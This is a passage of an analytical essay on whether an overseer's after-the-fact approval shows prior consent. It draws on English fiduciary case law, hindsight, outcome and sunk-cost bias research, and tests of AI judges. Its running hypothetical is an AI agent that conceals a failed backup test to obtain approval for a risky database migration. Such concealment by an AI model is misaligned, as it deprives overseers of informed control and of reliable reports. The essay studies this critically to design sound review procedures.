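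Murad also shows why a yes-or-no hypothetical test is incomplete, since the sisters would have approved the purchase but refused the terms. A manager told about the failed backup might likewise have agreed only if an engineer stayed on duty overnight. Recording that she "would have approved" would treat the agent as having had permission to run the migration without an engineer.

### The $179 million case

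The UK Supreme Court reconsidered these rules in *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025). When an extremely wealthy Georgian businessman died in 2008, his assets were spread around the world and often hidden. A company began recovering them for his family while negotiating a contract for the work. Three men who owed duties of loyalty to the business fell out with its owner and left in 2011. Before leaving, they had planned to take the contract for themselves and had disparaged the owner and the company to the family. They signed their own agreement with the family in 2012.

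The trial judge found that the men had made a net profit of $179 million. She let them keep 25% for their work and skill, a discretionary "equitable allowance", and ordered them to pay the remaining $134 million with interest. She also found that, if everyone had behaved properly, the parties would most likely have agreed to a 50% profit share. The men appealed, arguing that they would have won the contract even if they had resigned before doing anything disloyal, or that they should at least keep the half they would have received by agreement.

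Seven judges unanimously dismissed the appeal, and none would let a fiduciary defend himself by showing that the principal would have consented if asked. Lord Briggs, who gave the leading judgment with the agreement of three others, said the rule exists because people with a chance to profit are tempted to neglect their duty of loyalty. A fiduciary must avoid a conflict of interest unless the principal gives informed consent. If hypothetical consent were a defence, he could act first and argue about consent afterwards. The argument would depend mainly on matters he knows more about than the principal does, and few principals would risk an expensive lawsuit at that disadvantage.

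Lord Briggs denied that the rule exists because events are hard to reconstruct. For well over a century, English courts have worked out what would have happened without a breach of contract or an accident, and he thought they could do it here too. This fits Teng's account of how courts routinely prove hypothetical events. The judges exclude the question of hypothetical consent because asking it would affect how fiduciaries behave, so their refusal isn't evidence that the question has no answer.

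### Four judgments and a critic

The judges agreed on the result but not on the reason for it. Lord Briggs treats the payment of profits as a duty in its own right, much like repaying a debt, so it does not matter what would have happened without a wrong. Lord Burrows sees it as a remedy for disloyalty, but he still disregards any profits the fiduciary could have made lawfully, partly because this gives fiduciaries a reason to disclose and ask. He says it would be absurd, for example, to speculate about whether a principal would have let an agent keep some of a bribe.

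Lord Leggatt rejects deterrence as a justification, arguing that if it were a proper aim, the court could just as well make the fiduciary pay three times the profit. In his view the court should ask whether the fiduciary would have made the profit "but for" the breach, as it does for other wrongs. The comparison must change the defendant's conduct only as much as is needed to remove the breach. The men had a duty not to use the company's opportunity for themselves, so the court must imagine that they did not use it, in which case they would have made nothing. It should not imagine them asking for permission, because they had no duty to ask. He adds that if likely consent were as good as actual consent, a fiduciary who would probably get consent would not need to ask for it.

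Lord Leggatt therefore compares what happened with a different alternative from the one in the hypothetical test. If the wrong is acting without valid permission, the alternative is that the agent does not act. That comparison is coherent, but an organisation cannot use it to work out whether an overseer would have approved.

Lord Leggatt calls the result in Murad irrational. The parties were dividing a single sum, so whatever the man gained by lying, the sisters lost. Suppose, with invented figures, that his share came to £1 million and that an honest negotiation would have left him £600,000. The lie gained him £400,000 and cost the sisters the same amount, yet the majority's approach would take the full £1 million. That does look excessive as a measure of what the lie caused. Lord Briggs could answer that the rule has another purpose, but then nobody should cite it as a finding about what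 the victims wanted.

Lady Rose has some sympathy for the complaint that modern businesspeople unintentionally take on these duties through arrangements they made for tax reasons. But she points out that Parliament did not relax company directors' duties when it put them into statute in 2006, and concludes that any change should come from Parliament.

Wilde (2025), in *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule*, argues that the court treated two different defences as one. The first is that the fiduciary *could* have made the profit lawfully, because the principal would have agreed if asked. The second is that he *would* have done so, because without the breach he would in fact have asked and the principal would have agreed. Only the second is a "but for" argument as lawyers usually understand it. Wilde thinks that the court was right to describe the exclusion of the first defence as established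 law, but that it rejected the second without the separate evaluation it deserved and left a very vague test for future cases.

The distinction is a good one, and it applies directly to agents that conceal things. The hypothetical test resembles Wilde's first defence, since it assumes that the overseer learns the facts, whether or not this agent would ever have told her. A claim that the agent would have been honest on another occasion needs evidence about the agent as well as the overseer. Even so, Lord Briggs's main reason applies to both defences, because even a fiduciary who would have asked did not ask, and excusing him would weaken the incentive to ask.

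A Cambridge case note, *Accounting for Profits* (2025), finds the result so obvious that the decision could have been very short. It supports strictness because fiduciaries usually hold more power and information than the people they serve. It most sharply criticises the 25% allowance, whose basis it calls opaque. It is unconvinced by Lord Briggs's view that uncertainty about the allowance helps deter misconduct. It also notes that treating the allowance as part of calculating the true profit, as Lord Burrows suggests, may bring back some of the causal reasoning the court had excluded.

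### When the claim is for a loss

When a principal claims compensation, judges consider what would have happened without the breach, a question they exclude when she claims profits. In *Target Holdings v Redferns*, which the UK Supreme Court discusses at length, solicitors released a lender's money before the security for the loan was in place. They obtained the security later, and the borrower defaulted. The House of Lords held that the solicitors owed no compensation for the lender's loss if the lender would have suffered the same loss without the breach.

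*Swindle v Harrison* (1997) applied similar reasoning to concealment. Mrs Harrison had mortgaged her home to help buy a hotel, and her solicitors lent her the money to complete the purchase without disclosing the profit they would make on the loan. The business failed and she lost her home. The Court of Appeal concluded that she would have taken the loan even if the solicitors had told her everything, so their concealment had not caused her loss. *Brickenden*, also a claim for compensation, did not help her. Lord Leggatt quotes one of the judges in her case: "There is no equitable by-pass of the need to establish causation."

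Singapore's Court of Appeal took a middle course in *Sim Poh Ping v Winsta Holding* ([2020] SGCA 35). It allowed a disloyal fiduciary to argue that the loss would have happened anyway, but required the fiduciary to prove it once the principal had shown a breach connected with the loss. In *UVJ v UVH*, decided the same year, the court considered causation even in a claim for profits. Three brothers had voted an estate's few shares in favour of their own appointment as paid directors, but they kept their pay because the majority shareholders would have appointed them regardless. Lord Leggatt approves of that reasoning. Lord Briggs thinks the facts alone showed that the estate's votes had played no significant part, so there was no need to consider what would otherwise have happened.

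In version B of the migration, the company loses $40,000. If the manager had known about the 10% risk, she would have postponed at a cost of $30,000, so the concealment left the company $10,000 worse off. If the risk had been 5%, she would have gone ahead even if she had known, and the company would have lost the same $40,000, so the concealment would have caused no extra loss. Suppose instead that a human contractor who owed the company fiduciary duties ran the migration and secretly took an $8,000 bonus from the database seller. In England the company could claim that $8,000 at either level of risk, and he could not defend himself by arguing that the manager would have let him keep it.

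If the risk was about 6%, she might have agreed or refused, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the Singaporean approach, the contractor loses because he cannot show that she would have agreed. This is a sensible default for an organisation applying the hypothetical test, because the party that hid the facts also removed the chance to find out what she would have decided. Counting doubtful cases as approvals would also give people the strongest incentive to hide facts when the answer is least clear.

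### Why an actual yes is different

These rules may seem inconsistent. A principal's informed approval can validate an act after the fact, even if she gives it only because prices have moved in her favour. Yet strong evidence that she would have approved beforehand does not help a fiduciary when she claims his profits. If courts treated ratification as evidence of her earlier wishes, they would have to explain why they accept such weak evidence and refuse better evidence.

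Ratification is a decision, and the principal is entitled to make it for the reasons she has now. By ratifying, she exercises the control that the agent took from her. When a court guesses at her consent, somebody else exercises that control for her, usually at the request of the person who avoided asking. This is close to Enoch's point about who has the final say. Gray's case shows that courts do not treat a guess about consent as interchangeable with ratification. The company had given a release without full information, and a guess about what it would have done with that information could not repair the release.

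The law's acceptance of ratification therefore doesn't support using it to measure what an overseer would have said beforehand. An organisation may follow the law in letting an informed overseer adopt an act or waive a complaint. But if it wants to know whether she would have approved the act in advance, the better legal model is a claim for compensation, in which the court treats what she would have decided as a disputed fact and looks for evidence. Her later approval would be one piece of that evidence.

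### AI agents

An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which one agrees to act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A program is not a legal person, so it cannot give that agreement, owe a duty of loyalty or pay back a profit. When the manager approves the migration afterwards, she therefore doesn't release the software from any liability, though depending on the contract she may give up claims against the firm that supplied it.

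The conditions for ratification still make a useful checklist for a review procedure, since they deal with partial disclosure, approval under pressure and silence. However, DeMott notes that in the United States third parties are almost always the ones who rely on ratification, often to hold an employer liable for an employee's wrongs. If courts reason by analogy, a manager who approves of what an AI agent told a customer could be creating evidence for the customer's case against the company.

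The reasons for excluding hypothetical consent apply only in part to a program. Lord Briggs wanted people to know that they would lose their profits if they did not ask for consent. A program that holds no money has no profits to lose, so the incentive has to apply to the developers who train it and the companies that decide how much it may do without asking.

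## How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

The grain buyer who waits to see the price before ratifying is using new information sensibly, and the law allows it. A manager whose company applies the hypothetical test has a harder task, because she has to set aside what she has learned since the migration. Since the 1970s, psychologists have been testing how well people can do this, and they distinguish two kinds of error.

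Hindsight bias makes a known result seem to have been predictable. It distorts the manager's answer to "Would you have approved?" because that answer depends on how risky she thinks the migration would have looked beforehand. Outcome bias distorts the answer to "Was it right to go ahead?", even when people know exactly how risky the decision was. The manager could remember the 10% risk correctly and still think the decision was right because the migration succeeded.

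### Judging a war after learning who won

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began studying hindsight bias as a graduate student. According to *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein et al., 2016), he had read Paul Meehl's remark that clinicians have an exaggerated feeling of having known all along how their cases would turn out. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes the experiments that followed.

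In the first study, students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account, while others also read a sentence naming one of the four as the true outcome. Fischhoff varied which outcome he named, so most of these students were given a false one.

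Students who had not heard the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Reading that the Gurkhas won raised the average estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3% to 38.4%. Students seemed to read the same few facts as favoring whichever result they believed. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and reporting an outcome raised the probability students gave it in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

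His second experiment is closer to what a company asks of an overseer. He told 80 other students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than students who did not know it, and the instruction did not significantly improve their answers. A third group had to guess how students who did not know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were off by 8.7 points. Asking the manager what a typical colleague would have said is therefore unlikely to help.

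Even people who made a prediction beforehand can misremember it once they know the outcome. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. A replication record for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success and two failures. The success is *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021), which repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, moderate by the conventions of psychology. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025) reports the same experiment with 431 people in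 Brazil, which found no significant difference. The pooled effect across all its comparisons was only 0.12 standard deviations. The larger study deserves more weight, but the disagreement means that nobody should assume Fischhoff's 10.8 points would hold in an office. The participants also had no stake in the events they judged, whereas the manager is judging her own decision.

### From a shifted estimate to a yes

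Even a modest shift in the manager's estimate of the risk can turn a refusal into a ratification. Suppose the disclosure leaves out the 10% figure, but she would have put the risk at 10% if she had heard about the failed test that evening, which makes the odds of success 9 to 1. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people that an outcome had occurred multiplied the odds they gave it by 1.96 on average. If news of the successful migration does the same, the manager's odds rise to about 17.6 to 1, and she now thinks she would have put the risk at 5.4%. At that risk, the expected loss is about $27,000, less than the $30,000 cost of postponing, so she sincerely reports that she would have approved.

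This is only an illustration. Fischhoff's multipliers ranged from 1.2 to 3.5, and outcomes that had already seemed likely shifted least. A success that was 90% likely might therefore have less than the average effect, and the manager's answer changes only if the multiplier is at least 1.74. If the risk had been 50%, a multiplier of 1.96 would still leave her estimate at about one in three, so she would still say no. With effects of this size, hindsight bias matters mainly when the original decision was fairly close.

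A failure can lead the manager to the opposite mistake. If the true risk is 5%, she would have approved, but suppose the $500,000 disaster then happens. With the same multiplier, she now believes she would have put the risk at 9.4%, an expected loss of about $47,000, and says she would have refused. A multiplier of just over 1.2 would be enough to change her answer. Unlikely outcomes also changed the estimates of Fischhoff's students most, so a rare disaster may distort her answer more than an expected success does.

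If the disclosure includes the risk, she does not need to reconstruct it. That should prevent much of this problem, but it does not prevent outcome bias.

### The operation with an 8% risk

In the first of Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's classic 1988 experiments on outcome bias, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions, some identical except for the result, and rated the successful ones higher. With so few participants, the size of the effect was very uncertain, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 692 people recruited online, after registering their plans in advance (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

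The participants read about a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. Each participant read one of four versions, in which either the patient or his physician decided to operate and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants had to correctly answer a question about the 8% figure before they could continue. They then rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

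| Average rating of the decision | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician decided** | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| **Patient decided** | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Ratings were about 1.1 points lower when the operation failed, even though the decision and the stated risk were the same in every version. After a failure, participants judged the physician more harshly than the patient. Agents may be judged harshly too, since they also take risks that fall on someone else.

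Neither experiment included a group that heard no result, so we cannot tell whether success makes a decision look better than it was or failure makes it look worse. A company would need that comparison to know whether false ratification or false repudiation was the bigger danger.

People can be influenced by an outcome even when they believe it should not count. Among the 44 participants who said they should not consider the outcome, those who read about a success gave an average rating of 1.71, against 0.96 for those who read about a failure. This estimate is imprecise because few participants held that view. Most thought the outcome did matter, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

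Outcome bias would also be hard to detect from people's explanations, since only 116 participants, about one in six, mentioned the outcome when justifying their ratings. For example, a manager who approves the migration because it worked may give as the reason that the new database was overdue.

Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether most people in the same situation would go ahead with the operation, which is closer to the hypothetical test. The outcome affected these answers too, but less. The average was 4.04 out of 5 after a success and 3.78 after a failure, a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 for the rating of the decision. This is some reason to ask an overseer what she would have done rather than whether the agent did the right thing. But the evidence is thin, because the analysis was exploratory, it used only one scenario, and participants were predicting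 other people's choices.

Outcome bias also appears outside questionnaires. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it. In another study they cite, the results of risky investments affected how much people trusted financial agents, although chance had determined those results.

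### How important the concealed fact seems

Knowing the result also changes which facts seem to have mattered. Fischhoff asked his students to rate the relevance of each detail in the story from 1 to 7. One detail was that British officers in Nepal "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who did not know the result rated it 4.28 on average. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, presumably because it seemed to explain the victory, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Students in the second experiment showed a similar pattern even though he had asked them to disregard the result.

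The manager may reinterpret the failed backup test in the same way. In version A nobody needed the backup, so the failed test may come to seem like a technicality. If the company had lost its records, the same test would look like a warning that no sensible person could have ignored. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who made this point about Pearl Harbor: the signals pointing to the attack were easy to pick out afterward, but beforehand they had been obscure and had conflicting meanings.

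Hindsight is a problem for any procedure that depends on identifying the material facts. The court in *Brickenden* used materiality to avoid guessing about consent, but a person who knows the outcome can misjudge materiality too. After a success, the person writing the disclosure might leave out a risk that came to nothing. After a failure, they might describe the one warning that came true and omit five checks the migration had passed, which would have reassured the manager at the time. It would be safer to compile the list of concealed facts from the agent's logs before looking at the result.

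### What reduces the biases

Telling people to disregard the outcome barely worked in Fischhoff's experiment. He thought that people quickly fit a result into what else they know about an event, and may then struggle to imagine how it could have ended differently. If he is right, a manager should judge the migration better if she first writes down how it could have failed or, after a failure, how it could have succeeded. Psychologists often recommend such exercises. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, say that debiasing strategies have been effective in various areas. Imagining other outcomes is more promising against hindsight bias than against outcome bias, because participants in the operation study showed outcome bias even though they already knew that the patient had an 8% chance of dying.

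Aiyer and colleagues cite research from 2016 in which drawing people's attention to decision-makers' intentions before they evaluated the decisions reduced outcome bias. This method is awkward to apply to an agent that lied, because reminding the manager what the agent intended will also remind her that it misled her. Her resentment may then affect her answer more than the outcome did.

Showing people both outcomes may also help. Some of Baron and Hershey's students gave a decision the same rating whether it succeeded or failed because they remembered how they had rated it the first time. A company could describe both a successful and a failed migration and ask the manager for one answer covering both. Her answer would then be the same for either outcome, but it could still be wrong if she already knows which one happened and answers with that in mind.

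Seniority may weaken outcome bias, according to another study that Aiyer and colleagues cite, while making people more aware of their professional identity seems to strengthen it. An experienced overseer might therefore help a little, but is no substitute for hiding the outcome from the people who judge.

### When the outcome is good evidence

Most participants in the operation study thought that the outcome should count, and there is a reasonable argument for their view. Reviewers rarely know everything that the decision-maker knew, and the result can be evidence about what they don't know. Suppose that half of a company's agents prepare their migrations carefully and fail 5% of the time, while the other half are careless and fail 30% of the time. If a reviewer knows only that a migration failed, the probability that a careless agent ran it is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%, so the failure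 is useful evidence that she shouldn't ignore. A success is much weaker evidence, reducing the probability of carelessness only from 50% to about 42%.

Fischhoff accepted that learning an outcome can be a good reason to revise an estimate of how likely it was. A judge who had already seen four wars just like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas had won, should raise his estimate of their chances after hearing of another Gurkha victory. Fischhoff doubted that such reasoning explained his results, partly because historians had long complained that hindsight made events seem inevitable. But he conceded that there is no agreed way to determine the correct probability of a unique event.

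An outcome is evidence about the quality of a decision only if the reviewer is unsure of something that bears on that quality and the outcome is more likely under one possibility than another. If she already knows everything the agent knew, including a reliable figure of 10% for the risk, she can learn nothing more from the outcome about whether the decision was sound, because a 10% gamble fails one time in ten whether or not it was worth taking. The operation study is less clear-cut than it looks because a participant could reasonably suspect that the physician had overlooked something about this particular patient, and the experiment cannot separate that suspicion from bias.

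Even a sound inference from the outcome can be wrong to use in the hypothetical test. Suppose the agent's 10% estimate was an average of two possibilities it considered equally likely, a true risk of 2% and a true risk of 18%. A failure makes the higher figure nine times as likely as the lower one and raises the best estimate for a similar migration to about 16%. The manager should use this new estimate when she plans the next migration. But on the evening of the request, her best estimate would have been 10%, and she would have based her decision on that.

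There is an exception when the disclosure may be incomplete. If the migration fails in an unusual way, and the agent's later messages suggest it was prepared for exactly that problem, the failure is some evidence that the agent knew more than it has disclosed. The hypothetical test should include anything else the agent knew. The company would still do better to search the logs for those facts than to infer them from the damage.

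### When the overseer is an AI system

A company might ask another AI system to review what its agent did. A language model might have the same biases as people because it is trained on human writing, but recent experiments have had mixed results.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome was. In some versions the model was told which outcome had happened and instructed to set that aside and estimate its probability from the situation alone. The main test covered GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four gave the known outcome a slightly lower probability than when they had not been told the result, which is the reverse of hindsight bias. Without the instruction to set the outcome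 aside, estimates rose by 3.93 points in Claude Sonnet and 0.85 points in the higher Gemini setting. Both increases are below 5 points, which Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

These models seem to follow an instruction that Fischhoff's students could not, and may even overcorrect. However, the test items are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and Jhang does not claim to know what caused the lower estimates. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one moved the higher Gemini setting's estimates 4.53 points towards the known outcome.

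*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 study that repeated an experiment on how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. This may not conflict with the more reassuring results, since the 2024 study used older models and judging responsibility is different from estimating the chance of an everyday event. Ratification is closer to judging responsibility, because the overseer has to judge what somebody did.

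Nakayashiki's own experiment tested 11 models on 256 invented tasks to see whether they learn the wrong lesson from bad luck. Each task offered a choice between two tools, a better one that had succeeded in 80 to 93% of earlier runs and a worse one that had succeeded in 50 to 70%. A model read about a run in which an agent sensibly chose the better tool, but the tool failed by chance. The model then wrote a lesson for future runs. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson, along with the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run. These fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

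The result fits the argument that outcomes can be evidence. In some tasks, the record included a statement that failures were independent, so one failure could not be a sign of a continuing fault. The lesson's effect was much smaller in those tasks, at 4.2 percentage points after adjusting for the effect of the bad news itself, compared with 18.1 points in the other tasks. Part of what looks like outcome bias may therefore be a reasonable suspicion that the tool had broken, though the remaining 4.2 points are harder to justify.

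Lucky successes had almost no such effect. When an agent chose the worse tool and it happened to work, the lesson did little to make the next session choose it again. If AI overseers behaved the same way, they would be more likely to wrongly repudiate a good act than to wrongly ratify a bad one. But choosing a tool differs from approving a past act, and the choice of overseer would matter because six of the models accounted for most of the effect.

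Nakayashiki also added a three-sentence note to the instructions for writing lessons, telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand and to recommend a change only if the decision was unsound on that basis. The note reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. A different instruction, which used the same wording after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, reduced them to 3.1%. Neither remedy met the standard Nakayashiki had set in advance for every model.

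Researchers who test AI judges, models that grade other models' work, have mostly looked for faults other than outcome bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for 12 biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and finds severe bias in most of the judges, but it does not test whether knowing the outcome changes a verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes the nearest equivalent, "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores reasoning errors because the final answer is correct. A judge with that fault might well approve a reckless migration that succeeded. No AI overseer in these experiments was asked to approve a past action after learning both what the agent had concealed and how things turned out. A company could run that test cheaply by giving the same case to fresh sessions of the model and changing only the outcome.

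### Reading an answer in light of the result

In version A, both biases make the manager more likely to ratify a migration she would have refused beforehand. Her ratification is therefore weak evidence that she would have approved it. A rejection would be much stronger evidence that she would have refused, because she would be rejecting the migration despite the good result. In the earlier invented figures, half of all overseers would have approved beforehand, and 95% of those ratify. If 60% of those who would have refused also ratify after a success, a ratification raises the probability of prior approval from 50% to only 61%, while a rejection lowers it to 11%, if the manager is rejecting the migration and not just the lie.

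After a failure, the pattern reverses. If 50% of the managers who would have approved beforehand still ratify, and 10% of those who would have refused do, a ratification raises the probability that the manager would have approved to 83%. A rejection lowers it only to 36%, because half the managers who would have approved also reject once the risk has gone wrong. In version B, a rejection would be correct, since the manager would have refused, but the company could not be very confident of that from the rejection alone.

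A ratification in version B is weaker evidence than the 83% suggests, because undoing the migration would cost more than leaving it alone.

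## How sunk costs and irreversible actions change the verdict

In version B of the migration, the manager keeps the new database because undoing the move would cost $80,000 and keeping it costs $40,000. A rational manager who would have refused the migration that evening would also keep it, so keeping it doesn't mean the manager would have authorised it.

### Two calculations that share no figures

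On the evening of the request, a fully informed manager would have weighed the risk against the cost of postponing and approved the migration at any risk below 6%. Once the migration has gone wrong, she weighs the cost of leaving the fault in place against the cost of removing it. The original risk and the cost of postponing no longer affect her decision. She will keep the database whether her agent hid a 10% risk or a 5% risk, although she would have approved the migration only in the second case.

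Lowering the cost of reversal does not make the managers' later decisions better evidence of their earlier preferences. If undoing the migration cost $10,000 and removed the whole loss, both managers would undo it, so a reversal would reveal as little about those preferences as a decision to keep the database.

Reading "keep it" as authorisation would also favour agents whose mistakes are expensive to correct. The manager would reverse a $40,000 fault if reversing it cost $30,000 but keep it if reversing it cost $80,000, so the agent would seem to have had her authority only in the second case. The American rule on ratifying to avoid a loss guards against the same danger.

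Keeping something is better evidence that someone values it when keeping it costs money. Suppose the manager could remove the $40,000 fault by undoing the migration for $25,000, but keeps the database anyway. She may value it for reasons not reflected in those figures. But she may also be reluctant to waste what the company has already spent on it.

### Money already spent

Say the company has paid $60,000 to train its staff on the new database. That money is gone whether or not the manager reverses the migration, so it gives her no reason to keep the new database. Any future benefit from the training should already be in her figures. Letting the past spending influence her would be an example of the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue something because of what has already been spent on it.

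Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked 61 students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. Both trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and neither ticket could be returned or sold. More than half of the students (33) chose Michigan, the more expensive trip, even though they expected to enjoy it less. But when 181 other students answered the same question in a later experiment, only about a third chose Michigan. Those who had studied economics were no less likely to choose it than the rest.

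The same researchers ran a field experiment at a university theatre. They randomly assigned season-ticket buyers to pay the full price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because people were spending their own money and time, but only 54 buyers took part and the result was barely significant.

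Their best-known example is closer to the manager's position. Students imagined running an airline company that had spent 90% of a $10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar when a competitor started selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the rest of the budget to finish it. When another group was told that nothing had yet been spent and that the project would take the company's last $1 million, only 10 of 60 would have started it.

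Some of that gap may be sensible. The first group could get a $10 million plane by spending another $1 million, while the second would get only a $1 million plane for the same money. Arkes and Blumer ran the second version again with a $10 million plane, and again only 10 of 60 students said yes, but these students would have had to spend the full $10 million. No version offered someone with no sunk cost a $10 million plane for $1 million, so the experiment doesn't fully separate irrational attachment to past spending from the fact that a nearly finished project is cheap to finish. The ski trip experiment separates the two more clearly.

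Past spending also seemed to make people more optimistic. In a follow-up, students who had already invested in the plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success on average, while those who had not gave it 34%. A manager who has already spent $60,000 on training might likewise overrate the new database, and then conclude that she would have accepted a higher risk to get it. If so, sunk costs would distort both her decision to keep the database and her answer to the hypothetical test. However, the students were judging a project's future, while she would be judging a past decision.

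Later research broadly supports the basic effect. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 measurements from studies published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence for it. Its size depended on whether people were deciding about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, or about putting more money into an unfinished project. For the first kind of decision, the effect weakened with time, as it did at the theatre. It was larger among young people and students, who make up many of the samples, so the experiments may overstate it for an experienced manager. Familiarity with economic decisions didn't reliably protect people from it.

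Sunk costs seem to influence companies too. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions* describes research by Guenzel on acquisitions by publicly held firms. He found that sunk costs were related to how often firms later sold the businesses they had bought, although under standard economic assumptions there should be no relationship.

### The manager who signed the first approval

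The manager also has a personal stake in the migration because she approved it. If she now says it should never have gone ahead, she may seem to be admitting her own mistake.

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested whether this kind of responsibility makes people stick with a bad decision. He had 240 business students play an executive dividing development money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund, while others learned somebody else had chosen. The students then saw five years of results and divided a further $20 million. They gave far more to a failing choice when they had made it themselves.

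Attempts to replicate this finding have been less successful. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) used a Polish translation of Staw's materials with 365 people. Participants gave more money to the product that was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists that study as a failed replication and a 2022 attempt by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

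The Polish version left out a step that may matter for approval procedures. Staw asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly, but Białek and colleagues thought this would confuse the effect of responsibility with the effect of having thought harder about the decision. People may defend a choice mainly once they have given reasons for it. Many companies require approvers to write reasons, which would make the manager's position more like that of Staw's students. Nobody can tell from these two experiments alone whether giving reasons has this effect, since they also differed in language, decade and participants.

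Arkes and Blumer had mixed results when they varied people's involvement. Of the students who imagined being president of the company with the half-built plane, 85% would have finished it, compared with 64% of those who read about it as another company's project. But students chose the more expensive ski trip about as often when they had won both trips in a radio contest as when they had paid for them.

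Unlike all these decision-makers, a deceived overseer has an excuse. The manager thought she was approving a migration with a working backup, so she can reject the actual one without criticising her own judgment. The easiest way to defend her signature is to say, "I would never have signed if I had known." Her wish to justify herself then makes her more likely to reject the migration, even if the hidden risk was low enough that she would have accepted it beforehand.

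Her excuse is weaker if she could easily have discovered the truth. Suppose the backup log was attached to the request and she never opened it. If she now says that the failed test would have changed her mind, people will ask why she did not look. She may be more comfortable saying that the test was minor and that she would have approved anyway. A company should therefore find out whether the concealed fact excuses or embarrasses an overseer before interpreting her answer.

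Giving the later decision to someone else may help. Dunegan, a management researcher, tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. But a newcomer can also be influenced by sunk costs. In eight experiments with 6,076 people, *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* found that people also honour costs somebody else has borne. The newcomer also cannot say what the manager would have decided that evening. This matters less if a colleague who did not sign decides whether to keep the database, and the manager then says what she would have authorised, without having to defend the decision to keep it.

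### Getting used to what cannot be changed

An overseer's attitude may also change because the action can't be undone. Gilbert and Ebert (2002) reported that people liked a possession more when they could not exchange it. If that applied to the migration, the manager would like the new database more once her staff had deleted the old one, even if nobody had spent anything on training and the new one worked no better than she expected.

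Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) found that people tended to rationalise a rule limiting their freedom when it was certain to take effect, and to resist it when it might still be avoided. By analogy, a manager who hears about the failed backup test while the old database is still running might fight the migration, and the same manager might find good things to say about the migration a month later, when it can't be reversed. The analogy is loose, because an agent's action on false information is not a rule, and the manager may have disliked the lie more than the result.

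A common explanation for such changes is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with what they have done or must accept. They may reduce it by changing the belief. One of the theory's central predictions is that people who freely agree to argue against their own opinion will move towards the position they argued for, and further than people who had no choice. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this in many laboratories and did not reproduce the effect of free choice.

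That failure weakens the theory more than it weakens the two findings about irreversibility, because the laboratories did not test whether people come to like what they cannot exchange. The findings could be right even if the usual explanation for them is wrong, but with the explanation in doubt, we have less reason to expect the same pattern in a new setting such as an office approval. A company can reasonably guard against the possibility of growing acceptance, but it has no basis for discounting every late approval by a fixed amount.

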